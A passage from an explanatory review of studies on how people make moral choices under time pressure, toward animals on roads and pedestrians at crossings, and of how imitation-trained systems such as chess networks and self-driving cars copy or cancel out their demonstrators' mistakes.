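*How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar experiment that the same laboratory ran two years later with 93 people, who chose only between human victims. The short decisions lasted 1.2 or 1.6 seconds, and the long ones a little over four at most. Time pressure weakened the preferences for saving children and for saving other people over the elderly by about a third each. The preference for saving women seemed to weaken similarly, but the evidence was inconclusive.

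If all three shrank in proportion, a larger noise scale would explain it better than lapses would, and the ratios between the victims' weights would stay the same. The estimates are too uncertain to rely on this. Sütfeld and colleagues say people may have pressed the wrong key, misjudged someone's age or sex, or run out of time to think about what mattered to them. Their data can't separate these causes.

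Some evidence suggests that haste does more than add random errors. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers. In one, researchers first prompted some participants to feel protective, as a parent would. These participants hit a child less often than the others when they had to decide quickly, but there was no difference when they had more time. In another experiment, drivers on a mountain road had to sacrifice either themselves or a pedestrian. They usually sacrificed themselves, and did so more often with five seconds to decide than with 30, whereas random errors would have moved that share towards half.

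The worst performance in the review came from a simulator study of 32 drivers who had two seconds and poor visibility. In one scenario they could avoid five pedestrians without hitting anybody, and only 62.5 per cent managed it. In the other, avoiding the five meant hitting one person, and 43 per cent did so. Since more than a third hit the group even when they could have avoided everyone, the second result is weak evidence that most drivers would rather kill five people than one. Eye-tracking showed that drivers looked to the left and right less in the critical moments, so some may not have noticed an alternative.

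### Headsets and questionnaires

In their 2019 paper, Sütfeld and colleagues also tested whether people choose differently in a headset than on a questionnaire. In the paper's other experiment, 85 people faced dilemmas both as a three-dimensional scene and as text. About half used a headset, with roughly four seconds per decision, and the rest used an ordinary screen with no time limit. The researchers found little sign that these differences changed people's choices, although their estimates do not rule out moderate effects. Across both experiments, participants saved children in about 90 per cent of cases, women in about 60 and elderly people in about 10, which broadly resembles the pattern in the Moral Machine.

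The main exception was the elderly. Participants in the time-pressure experiment valued them more in the three-dimensional scene than in text, and this may be because the word "elderly" makes age more prominent than a figure on the road does. But some participants said they needed longer to tell old people from other adults in the scene, so the higher value may partly reflect a failure to recognise them as old.

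Four seconds seems to be enough for these choices. People with no time limit made between 72 and 82 per cent of their decisions within the time that the others had. The number of hours a week someone spent on video games didn't matter either, which is some reassurance that players weren't treating the victims as targets. When people have enough time to decide, a simulator therefore produces much the same answers as a survey, at far greater expense. It adds most when the researcher shortens the time, and the extra information is then largely about errors.

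### Whether cars should copy snap decisions

The 2017 paper argued that a car's ethical rules for a given situation should start from what people do in that situation. The philosopher Keeling (2017) made two objections in a commentary that shares the paper's title. First, right and wrong don't necessarily vary with context just because people's intuitions about harm do. Second, as critics of surveys also argue, facts about people don't determine how a car ought to behave. A driver about to crash can't be expected to make a considered judgment, but the engineers who program a car have time to think. Keeling would prefer that they start from a worked-out moral theory, such as utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one with the best overall consequences.

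Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018), in *Response*, answered that philosophers don't agree on which theory is best. A strictly utilitarian car might steer towards a cyclist because the cyclist was wearing a helmet. They also denied wanting cars to copy people without reflection. Human choices could help where theories conflict, draw attention to things theories neglect, such as the value of animals, and supply initial numbers for a car's decision rules. On snap judgments, they said the slow and fast trials had given "qualitatively similar results".

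That is a fair description of the broad ranking but a less convincing defence of the numbers, because haste changed the numbers most. The 2017 paper had used the inconsistency of the fast trials as an argument for leaving urgent decisions to algorithms. An engineer who wanted starting values would surely take them from the slow trials, because people's choices are better evidence of what they value when they have had time to make them. That reasoning is close to Keeling's.

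### Larger groups and the driver's own life

In a related experiment from Osnabrück, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (*Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, 2017) had 189 people choose between hitting one adult and hitting two, four or six. Seven people hit the larger group when it had two members, twelve when it had four, and seven when it had six.

These results show clearly that people would rather kill one person than two, but not how much more six lives count than two. If people had been weighing the numbers with some noise, mistakes should have become rarer as the group grew, and they didn't. The remaining 4 to 6 per cent look more like lapses, or disagreement by a few people, than close decisions.

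Context affected participants' choices less than Faulhaber and colleagues had expected. Most participants drove onto the pavement and killed someone there to save a larger group on the road. In other trials, the only way to avoid a group was to drive off a cliff. In the simplest model that fitted these choices, people sacrificed themselves when the group had five or more members.

This doesn't show how much people value their own lives. Some participants said afterwards that the car had seemed too slow to kill anyone. They could have hit the group expecting broken bones, and an analyst who assumed they expected deaths would think them far more selfish than they were. Driving off a virtual cliff is also harmless, so other participants may have looked more selfless than they are. In a study of 15 people that Pucci and Gagliardi describe, nobody sacrificed themselves.

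### Real mice

People in a simulator know that nobody will get hurt. To test whether people choose differently when they believe the harm is real, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought 192 students one at a time into a room with an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered any shocks, but the students didn't know that. A separate group of 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

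Among the students who faced real mice, 16 per cent let the five mice get the shock, while 34 per cent of those who only imagined the choice said they would. Lapses are unlikely to explain the difference, because the students had 20 seconds to press a single button. Bostyn and colleagues speculate that people may be bad at imagining such a moment, or that refusing to harm the single mouse may sound better than it feels when five others are about to suffer.

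On average, the students put the chance that no shock would come at 55 per cent, though only 12 were certain of it and most felt very uncomfortable. Leaving out the sceptics did not change the results. Students with more empathy for mice felt worse about the decision, but their empathy did not predict which option they chose, so their choices were a poor guide to how much they cared about the mice.

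A more disputed finding is that individual students' answers to ten standard trolley-style dilemmas predicted what they said about imaginary mice but didn't significantly predict what they did with real ones. Critics pointed out that the two relationships didn't differ significantly from each other, and in their reply Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded that the study was too small to test for a difference. Plunkett and Greene (2019) also disputed the null result, but agreed that hypothetical judgments can't replace studying real decisions.

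In a later, larger experiment, reported in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants decided whether two volunteers would receive a real, painful shock or a third would receive it instead. Their earlier answers to hypothetical dilemmas predicted their choices, but Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the link "only very modest".

Each participant then faced the same choice again, and about a third switched, mostly to share the pain out fairly. A model with one fixed value per victim cannot represent that motive. It would treat the switching as noise, because someone choosing at random each time, with a 79 per cent chance of picking one particular option, would also switch in about a third of cases. The model could therefore mistake a deliberate value for error, whereas in the virtual cars errors could be mistaken for weak values.

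### Without a brake

Pucci and Gagliardi report several complaints about the realism of the 2017 driving experiment. Participants did not know why they were in the car, they steered with a keyboard, and a tone signalled when to decide, although the view from the driver's seat was more lifelike. The car also had no brake, which is a bigger problem than any of those complaints for anyone who wants moral weights.

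At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers 56 metres in four seconds. A driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard on a dry road will stop in about 35 metres. So the slow trials gave cleaner data, but they put people in a situation that a real driver would normally end by stopping. With one second of warning, the car has only 14 metres to go and arrives before the driver's foot reaches the pedal. Trials this short are closer to a real emergency, but they also have the most lapses.

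In these experiments, as in the Moral Machine, participants never had to weigh a victim's safety against time or comfort. Ordinary driving is full of such decisions, such as how early and how much to slow down for an animal that might not cross. Two drivers could rank all 17 obstacles identically even if only one of them ever slows down for deer at dusk.

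## What drivers do on real roads: decoy animals and pedestrians at crossings

Researchers have also studied people driving their own cars, with working brakes, who didn't know they were being watched. Some researchers put a fake animal on the road and count the cars that hit it. Others send a pedestrian to a crossing and count the cars that pass before one stops. These drivers have no reason to act more kindly than usual, but the researchers usually learn only what the car did and not the driver's reasons.

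### A snake between the lanes

The Long Point causeway in Ontario runs between a protected wetland and a bay of Lake Erie, and biologists who walked it over several years counted more than 32,000 dead animals. According to MeatEater's *Studies Show 3% of Drivers Swerve to Hit Snakes and Turtles*, many dead reptiles lay where tyres rarely go, so the biologists suspected that some drivers were aiming at them. Ashley, Kosloski and Petrie (2007), in *Incidence of Intentional Vehicle-Reptile Mortality*, tested the suspicion between July and October 2005:

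1. They put one of four things in the centre of the road, between the painted dashes: a fake snake, a fake turtle, a disposable cup or a barely visible line of grease. A car that kept to its lane would miss all of them.
2. From a hiding place about 20 metres away, observers recorded whether each driver hit the object, missed it or stopped to rescue it.
3. They counted only cars more than 250 metres from any other vehicle, so that other traffic did not affect what drivers saw or did.
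4. They left each object out for about 15 minutes at a time, to limit the number of drivers who passed it twice, and continued until they had counted 500 cars for each.

The totals and ratios that Ashley and colleagues report imply these counts:

| Object | Hits per 500 cars | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Snake | 31 | 6.2% |
| Turtle | 22 | 4.4% |
| Cup | 16 | 3.2% |
| Grease line | 13 | 2.6% |

Drivers hit the two decoy reptiles in 5.3 per cent of 1,000 passes. They ran over a smear of grease in 2.6 per cent, presumably because their cars drifted across the centre line by accident. Ashley and colleagues subtracted the second figure from the first and concluded that about 2.7 per cent of drivers had hit a reptile on purpose. Another 33 drivers stopped to rescue one, while nobody stopped for the cup, according to MeatEater. The remaining 91 per cent drove past, but this is weak evidence of how they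 value reptiles, because driving straight on did the animal no harm.

The grease line served as a control, showing roughly how many collisions with reptiles were accidents. If camera cars had recorded the same 1,000 passes, the files would contain 53 collisions with reptiles. About half would have happened with no reptile there, but an analyst watching the recordings could rarely be sure which half. An analyst could try to estimate the number of accidents from a carmaker's recordings of empty road. But real snakes turn up in particular places, seasons and weather, where drivers might drift more or less than usual. Ashley and colleagues avoided this problem by randomizing the order of objects and sites.

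Placing the decoys between the lanes also made it easier to tell deliberate hits from accidental ones. The driver in the earlier example hit the dog by failing to act, which has many innocent explanations. At Long Point, a driver who carried on normally would miss the animal, and the control accounts for most of those who hit it by drifting.

### How firm the 2.7 per cent is

The standard error of the difference is √(0.053 × 0.947/1,000 + 0.026 × 0.974/500), or about 1 percentage point, so the 95 per cent range for deliberate hits is 0.7 to 4.7 per cent. The range would be somewhat wider if many drivers passed more than once.

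Using the cup as the control lowers the estimate to 2.1 per cent, with a range from about zero to 4.2. The comparison with grease includes drivers who enjoy crushing anything on the road, and using the cup excludes them. The excess over the cup is 3.0 points for the snake (0.4 to 5.6) and 1.2 for the turtle (−1.2 to 3.6). So the experiment gives fairly good evidence that some drivers target snakes, but not that they target turtles more than litter.

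The subtraction also assumes that drivers drift over the centre equally often whatever is lying there. Some who would have drifted over it may see the snake and steer back. Each of them offsets one driver who aimed at it, so the true share of deliberate hits could be above 2.7 per cent. It could also be lower, because some drivers might stare at a strange object and drift towards it without meaning to.

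Men hit the reptiles in 6.2 per cent of their passes and women in 1.5 per cent, though the women's figure is based on only three hits. *Are you a reptile killer?* (Hill, 2007), a newspaper report on the study, notes that men were more likely to hit any of the objects, so some of the gap may come from men keeping less carefully to their lane rather than from a difference in attitude.

Even a deliberate hit doesn't directly reveal how much moral weight a driver gives the animal. Scott Petrie, one of the researchers, told Hill that some drivers had apparently sped up and ridden the centre line to reach the snake. He suggested that some people do it for kicks and others think they are doing everyone a favour. According to MeatEater, many local people disliked snapping turtles for eating ducklings, so a driver who aimed at the turtle might have wanted to protect the ducklings. The rescues are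 ambiguous too, because some people who stopped wanted to take the reptile home. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Turtles' tough crossing*, the psychologist Hal Herzog says of people who run over turtles that "it just seems fun at the time". If that is right, these drivers meant to hit the animal but had not considered whether they should, and some might be ashamed of it afterwards.

A small share of such drivers can kill many turtles. About 2.5 vehicles a minute use the causeway during the day, so a turtle that takes ten minutes to cross will meet about 25 of them. If 2.7 per cent of drivers would aim at it, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.973²⁵, or 50 per cent. Over the range from 0.7 to 4.7 per cent, the chance rises from 16 to 70 per cent. Someone counting dead turtles could therefore conclude that hostility is widespread on a road where at least 19 drivers in 20 would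 leave a turtle alone.

### Bottles, hoses and chicks

A Brazilian experiment suggests a different motive. In *Intentional snake road-kill*, Secco, Ratton and colleagues (2014) put metre-long cloth snakes and plastic bottles on a road between two nature parks and filmed them for four days. They had no equivalent of the grease line, so they called a hit intentional if the vehicle left its natural path and clearly moved towards the object. By that standard, drivers deliberately hit snakes 42 times and bottles 31 times, a difference that was not statistically significant. They concluded that some drivers on long roads will run over any small object, whether or not they recognise it as a snake.

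That may be true, but the counts don't establish it. If the hits were independent, the ratio of snake hits to bottle hits could plausibly be anywhere from 0.85 to 2.2. The ratio of snake hits to cup hits in Ontario was 1.9, which is within that range, so the two experiments are compatible.

Other experiments suggest that drivers do tell objects apart. For *Driver bias in intentional wildlife-vehicle collisions*, Wilkinson and Derting put a model snake, a model turtle and a red cup on roads around Murray, Kentucky. Drivers hit the snake significantly more often than the other two, and hit the turtle about as often as the cup. In a Kansas experiment in the 1980s, drivers hit a rubber snake more often than a black hose of much the same shape.

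Mesquita, Lipinski and Polidoro (2015), in *Less charismatic animals are more likely to be "road killed"*, placed plastic spiders, snakes and chicks on three roads in southern Brazil, with a leaf as the control. Drivers ran over the spiders and snakes, but not the chicks, significantly more often than the leaf. The chicks were the only models anyone tried to rescue. Fear or dislike of snakes and spiders explains this better than poor eyesight or a general taste for crushing things, since drivers treated small animals differently according to what they were. Twice, people on foot tried to kill a model snake with stones or pieces of wood, and they had plenty of time to see what it was.

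Two informal counts often appear beside these studies. Nathan Weaver, a student at Clemson University in South Carolina, judged that 7 of 267 drivers swerved to hit a rubber turtle on one road, and 1 of 50 did on another. The first figure, 2.6 per cent, is close to the Ontario estimate, but this means little because Weaver judged intent by eye and had no control. Faunalytics' *Intentional Vehicle-Wildlife Collisions* describes a video by the engineer Mark Rober in which 60 of 1,000 drivers went out of their way to hit a rubber tarantula, snake or turtle on the shoulder, and none swerved to hit a leaf.

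### Words and decoys

Two Australian studies compared what people said with what drivers did. Wolfe, Fleming and Bateman (2019), in *Surveying attitudes toward reptiles on roads*, surveyed motorists online and then put rubber snakes, lizards and control objects on the shoulder of a road in Perth. Beckmann and Shine (2012), in *Do drivers intentionally target wildlife on roads?*, asked drivers in the Northern Territory about snakes, frogs and cane toads, a toxic invasive species, and put models of each on a highway. The table also includes the Kansas experiment and a 2016 survey by Crawford and Andrews, which Faunalytics summarises.

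| Animals | What people said | What drivers did |
|---|---|---|
| Reptiles, Perth (Wolfe and colleagues) | Average concern for animals' welfare was 8.0 out of 10, and average likelihood of a rescue was 7.1 | 79% ignored the object; in 1,500 observations, one driver attempted a rescue and none deliberately hit a reptile |
| Cane toads, Northern Territory (Beckmann and Shine) | 25% said they ran over toads on purpose | Hit model toads no more often than chance |
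| Snakes and other animals, Kansas (MeatEater) | Students said they would deliberately hit snakes more often than other animals | Hit a rubber snake more often than a hose |
| Snakes and turtles (Faunalytics; Ashley and colleagues) | Hitting a snake would distress drivers less than hitting a turtle | Hit the snake in 6.2% of passes and the turtle in 4.4% |

People's answers were a poor guide to how often they would act, but a better one to which animals they favoured. The Perth result resembles the gap between what tourists in Tasmania intended to do and what they reported doing. The survey and the road involved different people, and some drivers may not have noticed a rubber lizard on the shoulder or had anywhere safe to stop, so the Perth result doesn't prove hypocrisy. The position of the models may also explain why nobody aimed at them. Secco and colleagues found that drivers hit objects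 in the centre of the road more often than objects at the edge, and suggest that swerving towards the edge is riskier.

The toad result is more surprising, because people claimed to be crueller than they were. If a quarter of drivers had aimed at every toad, the effect would have been obvious. Perhaps drivers aim at toads only occasionally, or perhaps killing an invasive pest sounds public-spirited in the Northern Territory. If the second explanation is right, people exaggerate in whatever direction their neighbours approve of, even when that makes them sound crueller.

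### Waiting at the kerb

Pedestrian experiments usually ask whether drivers treat some people worse than others. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014), in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, recruited three Black and three White men in their twenties, matched them for height and build, and dressed them in identical clothes. The men took turns to walk up to a marked crossing in central Portland, Oregon, face the traffic and wait at the kerb. Oregon law required drivers to stop only for someone who had stepped into the road, so the experiment tested courtesy rather than obedience to the law. Across 88 usable trials with 168 drivers, the results were:

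| | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| First car stopped | 55.6% | 48.8% |
| Average number of cars that passed first | 0.98 | 2.02 |
| Two or more cars passed | 22.2% | 45.2% |
| Average wait | 7.4 seconds | 9.8 seconds |

The difference in how often the first car stopped could easily be due to chance, but the other three differences were statistically significant. If every driver had independently been as likely to stop as the first, an average of 0.8 cars would have passed a White pedestrian and 1.05 a Black pedestrian. The actual average for Black pedestrians was almost twice that, so most of the gap arose after one driver had already failed to stop. Goddard and colleagues suggest that drivers may have copied the car in front. If so, the drivers who passed the same man didn't each make a separate judgment about him. The experiment also had only three men in each group,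 so one man whom drivers found easy to ignore could have shifted the averages.

Three years later, the same research group found a different pattern. Kahn, McMahon and colleagues (2017), in *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, sent men and women to another Portland junction before and after the city painted a crossing there. At the painted crossing, the first car stopped for 59 per cent of White pedestrians and 49 per cent of Black pedestrians, but this time there was no significant racial difference in waiting times or in the number of cars that passed. Among the drivers who did stop, about 70 per cent went past the stop line when the pedestrian was Black, compared with a little under half when the pedestrian was White. (Only one Black woman took part in that phase, but the pattern holds without her.)

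Marking the crossing affected drivers far more than the pedestrian's race did. At the unmarked junction, which was already a legal crossing, the first car stopped in 9 of 319 trials. After the city added stripes, signs and a stop line, it stopped in 208 of 380. In the logit model's terms, these changes raised the log odds of stopping by about 3.7, while the racial gap at the marked crossing was 0.4. The two phases used different pedestrians and took place nine months apart, but Portland's drivers can't have come to care that much more about pedestrians in that time. Much of their yielding must depend on what the road leads them to expect and what other people will expect of them. An analyst who compared the two sets of recordings without allowing for the markings would badly misjudge how much these drivers valued a pedestrian's safety.

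Results from Las Vegas are less consistent. *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017), a study led by Courtney Coughenour, had one Black and one White woman cross in a richer and a poorer neighbourhood. In the richer one, significantly more cars drove through the crossing while the Black woman was already in the road than while the White woman was. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *UNLV Study Finds That Motorists Are Less Likely to Yield* (2017) reports that 20.6 per cent of motorists failed to yield to the Black woman in the crossing, compared with 2.9 per cent for the White woman. Denning's *The Role of Race—and Brain Science—in Pedestrian Fatalities* reports no significant racial difference in the poorer neighbourhood. Because the study used only one woman of each race, it can't separate the effect of race from other differences between them,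 such as how confidently they walked.

Coughenour, Abelar and colleagues (2020), in *Estimated car cost as a predictor of driver yielding behaviors for pedestrians*, later filmed 461 cars at two Las Vegas crossings. Drivers yielded 31 per cent of the time to White pedestrians and 25 per cent to Black pedestrians, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the street, the crossing attempt, the pedestrian's sex and the price of the car. Drivers who met the same crossing attempt tended to behave alike, which again suggests that they copy each other.

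Together, these experiments make it likely that some American drivers give way less readily to Black pedestrians. The size of the difference varies between experiments, as does the point in the encounter at which it appears.

### Expensive cars

In the 2020 Las Vegas study, only the car's price significantly predicted whether drivers yielded. The odds of yielding fell by about 3 per cent for each extra $1,000 of estimated value. This fitted a well-known result from California. For *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012), an observer rated the status of 152 cars from one to five and recorded whether each cut off a pedestrian at a marked crossing. Overall, 35 per cent did. Each step up in status multiplied the odds of failing to yield by about 1.5, with a 95 per cent range from 1.02 to 2.1. Only five cars were in the lowest category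 and 13 in the highest.

Piff and colleagues attributed the result to people's values. In separate laboratory studies, they found that people of higher social class lied and cheated more, and that their more favourable attitudes to greed partly accounted for this. But they did not measure the attitudes of the drivers at the crossing.

The driving result has not held up well. *The relationship between social class and unethical and prosocial (traffic) behavior* (2023) repeated the crossing experiment in Austria with 374 drivers and found no significant effect of car status. It also found none among another 365 drivers at an unmarked crossing, where stopping was only a courtesy. In *Social status and unethical behavior*, Jung and colleagues (2023) ran two large preregistered replications of Piff's field studies and found no evidence of the effect. These replications are better evidence than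 the original, though there may still be a small effect in some places.

Even a reliable effect wouldn't have shown that owners of expensive cars were greedy. Coughenour and colleagues point out that richer people walk less for transport, so they may be less used to yielding to pedestrians. The Austrian paper cites research in which people of lower social class paid more attention to other people. An observer could mistake a driver's failure to look at the pedestrian for selfishness.

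### Not caring, not thinking or not seeing

The racial gap could arise in several ways. Some drivers may consciously give Black pedestrians less weight. Others may have a bias that affects their quick decisions but that they would reject if someone pointed it out, so it isn't a moral weight. Drivers might also notice Black pedestrians later, or misjudge whether they intend to cross.

Goddard and colleagues say they can't identify the source from their experiment, but they think unconscious bias fits better than deliberate discrimination because drivers decide quickly, anonymously and with many distractions. Coughenour makes the same judgment in UNLV's account of the 2017 study. This guess is reasonable, but it rests on other psychological research, since none of these researchers questioned the drivers.

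Failing to see the pedestrian at all probably explains little of the racial gap. Suppose drivers in the second Portland experiment noticed every White pedestrian and stopped for 59 per cent of the people they noticed, whatever their race. They would have had to miss 17 per cent of Black pedestrians to stop for only 49 per cent of them. That seems too many, since each pedestrian stood alone at a marked crossing, facing the traffic, on a clear afternoon. It is more plausible that drivers noticed Black pedestrians a second late. That would make them less likely to stop, and those who did stop would do so closer to the pedestrian, as they did in Portland. But drivers might also stop closer because they felt less obliged to leave room.

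Better designs could distinguish between these explanations:

- **Vary the warning.** If the gap comes from haste or late recognition, it should shrink when drivers can see the pedestrian from further away. A considered preference should survive the extra time.
- **Track the driver's eyes.** Goddard and colleagues recommend driving simulators, where an eye-tracker could show when each person first looked at the pedestrian. The disadvantage is that people in a simulator know that someone is watching.
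- **Count only lone cars.** The Ontario researchers did this with their reptiles, and it would remove the effect of copying the car in front.
- **Use many pedestrians.** With dozens of people in each group, one person's posture or expression would hardly matter.
- **Ask afterwards.** Researchers could stop drivers further down the road and ask whether they had seen anyone waiting and what they thought they ought to have done. Some would lie, but drivers who remember nobody are different from drivers who remember and make excuses.

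### A driver built from equations

A mechanistic model is designed to reproduce behaviour from explicit assumptions about what people see, want and expect. In *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration*, Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023) used such models to find out what produces yielding between one driver and one pedestrian. They wanted to reproduce five habits that other researchers had observed. Drivers brake harder than necessary to encourage a pedestrian to cross, or speed up when they don't intend to give way. Pedestrians hesitate in front of both yielding and non-yielding cars, and often step out before a yielding car has stopped.

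The simulated driver's basic reward at each moment was

K = k₁v − k₂v² − k₃a²

where v is speed, a is acceleration and the k's are positive constants. Progress is good, but high speed and hard acceleration or braking are unpleasant. The driver also pays a cost for ignoring a pedestrian's priority. Markkula and colleagues then added assumptions from different branches of psychology and checked which habits appeared.

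| Assumptions | Habits the model could reproduce |
|---|---|
| Each person looks half a second ahead and wants to avoid a collision | Pedestrians hesitate before a yielding car, and step out before it stops |
| Each person also guesses what the other intends | Some versions add hesitation before a car that isn't yielding |
| Each person looks further ahead and considers how their own actions will affect the other | Drivers brake early to encourage crossing, and speed up slightly to go first |
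| People see distances imprecisely | Pedestrians hesitate before a car that isn't yielding, because misjudging its arrival could be disastrous |

The model matched when 60 volunteers crossed a virtual road only when it also combined uncertain observations over time and waited for enough evidence before acting. The finished model predicted well who would go first in 1,280 simulator encounters between real people, although the researchers had not fitted it to those encounters.

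The reward function gives no value to the pedestrian's welfare. The simulated driver brakes early because it predicts that the pedestrian will then cross sooner and delay the car less, although an observer could mistake this for courtesy or concern. Real drivers who refuse to give way speed up more than the model does, and Markkula and colleagues suggest that some may want to shorten the pedestrian's wait. The same acceleration could therefore be selfish or considerate. Saving time is a much less likely motive for most of the drivers who stopped for a fake turtle.

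Markkula and colleagues acknowledge that a different set of mechanisms might explain the same behaviour, perhaps including simple habits that involve no prediction. Their model also covers only a car and a pedestrian on straight paths that cross at right angles. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) argues that such models are hard to extend to more varied traffic because they are complicated and depend on strong assumptions. But an analyst who leaves those mechanisms out also makes a strong assumption, as in the example of the black cats.

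## What trained systems copy from their demonstrators

Copied mistakes are easiest to identify when everyone agrees on what the demonstrator was trying to do. Chess is a good test case because nearly all players want to win, and chess programs can measure how much each move helps or hurts their chances. A player who leaves a queen undefended probably still values it, and may be tired, careless or bad at chess.

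### Copied blunders

McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained nine networks called Maia on games from Lichess, a free chess website. Each network learned from 12 million games between players with similar ratings (scores that rise when a player wins and fall when they lose). The training was a form of behavioural cloning, in which the network predicted the human's next move from the current position and the moves leading up to it.

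Each Maia model predicted best for players near the level it had trained on, and got a little over half of their moves right. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also tested versions of Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, that looked only a limited number of moves ahead. These matched human moves 33 to 41 per cent of the time and predicted strong players better than weak ones, which suggests that limiting a strong program's search does not lead it to make the same mistakes as a beginner.

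The researchers define a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Blunders are harder to predict than good moves, but Maia predicted them better than Leela, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, did. Maia became 5 to 10 points worse at predicting people's moves when the researchers let it work through possible replies before choosing. It seems to have learned how a position looks to someone who doesn't calculate very far ahead.

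A later version, Maia-2, copies errors even more closely. It is a single network that takes the players' ratings as an input, so it can imitate players of different strengths. *Maia-2* (2024) reports that it gave more probability than the original Maia to the moves people had played, and that the improvement was larger for errors and blunders than for the best moves. *Playing Dumb* (2026) collects more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones.

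Maia has also copied some human habits, but not all. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) checked it for biases that other researchers had documented in people, and found that it favoured captures and checks over quieter moves. It also neglected moves at the edges of the board more than Leela did. It didn't show the human reluctance to move pieces backwards.

Researchers training chess models had to decide which moves to count as demonstrations. McIlroy-Young and colleagues discarded moves by players with less than 30 seconds left, because players short of time sometimes move at random. *Chessformer* (2026), which introduces Maia-3, also drops hurried moves and rebalances the games so that every skill level counts equally. Carmakers would find it harder to filter their data this way, because driving records don't show when a driver has run out of time to think.

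### When mistakes cancel out

A copy can also play better than everyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on Lichess games, leaving out games by players above a certain rating. They then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a network favours its most likely move. At a temperature of 1, the network chooses each move with the probability it learned. The usual formula replaces each probability p with p^(1/τ), where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. If a driving network gives braking a probability of 70 per cent and not braking 30 per cent, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of braking to 84 per cent, and near zero the car almost always brakes.

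Two of the networks were trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300, respectively. At a temperature close to zero, both played at about 1,500. A network trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not outplay those players.

Zhang and colleagues prove that in an idealised setting, where every player is equally likely to appear in every position, no network sampling at a temperature of 1 can beat its best demonstrator. At that temperature, the network's move probabilities are the average of the players' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best player's. At temperatures near zero, the network always makes the most common move, which works like taking a vote among the players.

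Whether voting helps depends on how the mistakes are spread. Suppose that 40 per cent of players find the right move in some position.

| What the other 60% play | A copy that samples | A copy that takes the commonest move |
|---|---|---|
| Six different wrong moves, 10% each | Right 40% of the time | Always right |
| The same tempting capture (45%) or something else (15%) | Right 40% of the time | Always wrong |

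The players are equally good in both rows. Voting selects the right move when they err independently, because no single mistake gets many votes, but it preserves any mistake they share.

This may explain why the network trained on players up to 1,500 did not improve. Zhang and colleagues found that moves varied less in its training games than in the other two sets. They suggest that random errors account for the gap between players rated 1,000 and 1,500, but not for the gap between 1,500 and 2,000. Lowering the temperature of the weakest network raised its chance of winning by about 2 percentage points in an average position, but by more than 5 in some, which is also what one would expect if weak players mostly play sensibly and occasionally blunder.

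In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea with invented facts. They created 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer, but only about as many as a single expert when it sampled its answers. Abreu and colleagues warn that real people often share their misconceptions, so choosing the most likely answer won't always work.

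They also show how a copy can do better than its demonstrators without voting, if people mostly appear in the records doing what they are good at. Suppose a country driver handles 90 per cent of encounters with deer well but only 50 per cent of busy junctions, and a city driver does the reverse. Over equal numbers of both, each driver handles 70 per cent well. If the country driver supplies 80 per cent of the deer scenes and the city driver 80 per cent of the junctions, a network that samples from the records will handle 82 per cent of each well. This assumes that people who meet a lot of deer get better at sparing them, but Ramp and colleagues suspected that local drivers in their Australian park had become complacent about small animals.

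A self-driving car that takes the most common action among its demonstrators will lose most of their lapses, because different drivers look at their phones at different moments. But it will keep the errors that come from the limits of human eyesight, such as missing a black cat in the dark, and from rules of thumb that most drivers share.

### Copying drivers who meet a turtle

A vote can correct chess players' mistakes because the players all want to win, but drivers who meet a turtle don't all want the same thing. Suppose, roughly in line with the Ontario decoy experiment, that 2.7 per cent of drivers aim at a turtle between the lanes, 3.3 per cent stop to rescue it and 94 per cent drive past. (This leaves out drivers who hit it by accident.) Suppose also that the turtle takes ten minutes to cross and meets 25 cars, all trained on these drivers, and that any car that aims at it hits it.

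| How the cars use the records | What each car does | What happens to the turtle |
|---|---|---|
| Sample an action | Aims 2.7% of the time, stops 3.3%, drives past 94% | A car hits it first: 35%; a car stops first: 43%; neither: 21% |
| Take the commonest action | Drives past | Crosses without help |
| Average the steering and speed | Passes about 2 cm closer and 3% slower | Crosses without help |

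The cars that sample aim at the turtle as often as the drivers they learned from, so every owner now has a car that will occasionally do it, although one driver in 37 wanted this. The chance that all 25 cars drive past is 0.94²⁵, or 21 per cent. If they don't all drive past, the first car to do something else has a 45 per cent chance of aiming at the turtle.

Driving networks behave less kindly than the human drivers they copy. A person who rescues a turtle stops, gets out and carries it across the road. The network learns only steering and acceleration, so it copies the stop but can't carry the turtle. Unless a passenger takes over, the car will keep waiting in the road.

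Copying the most common action protects this turtle, but it discards the behaviour of drivers who rescue turtles as well as that of drivers who aim at them. The protection also depends on where the turtle is. If it were in front of the wheels and most drivers didn't notice it in time, the most common action would kill it.

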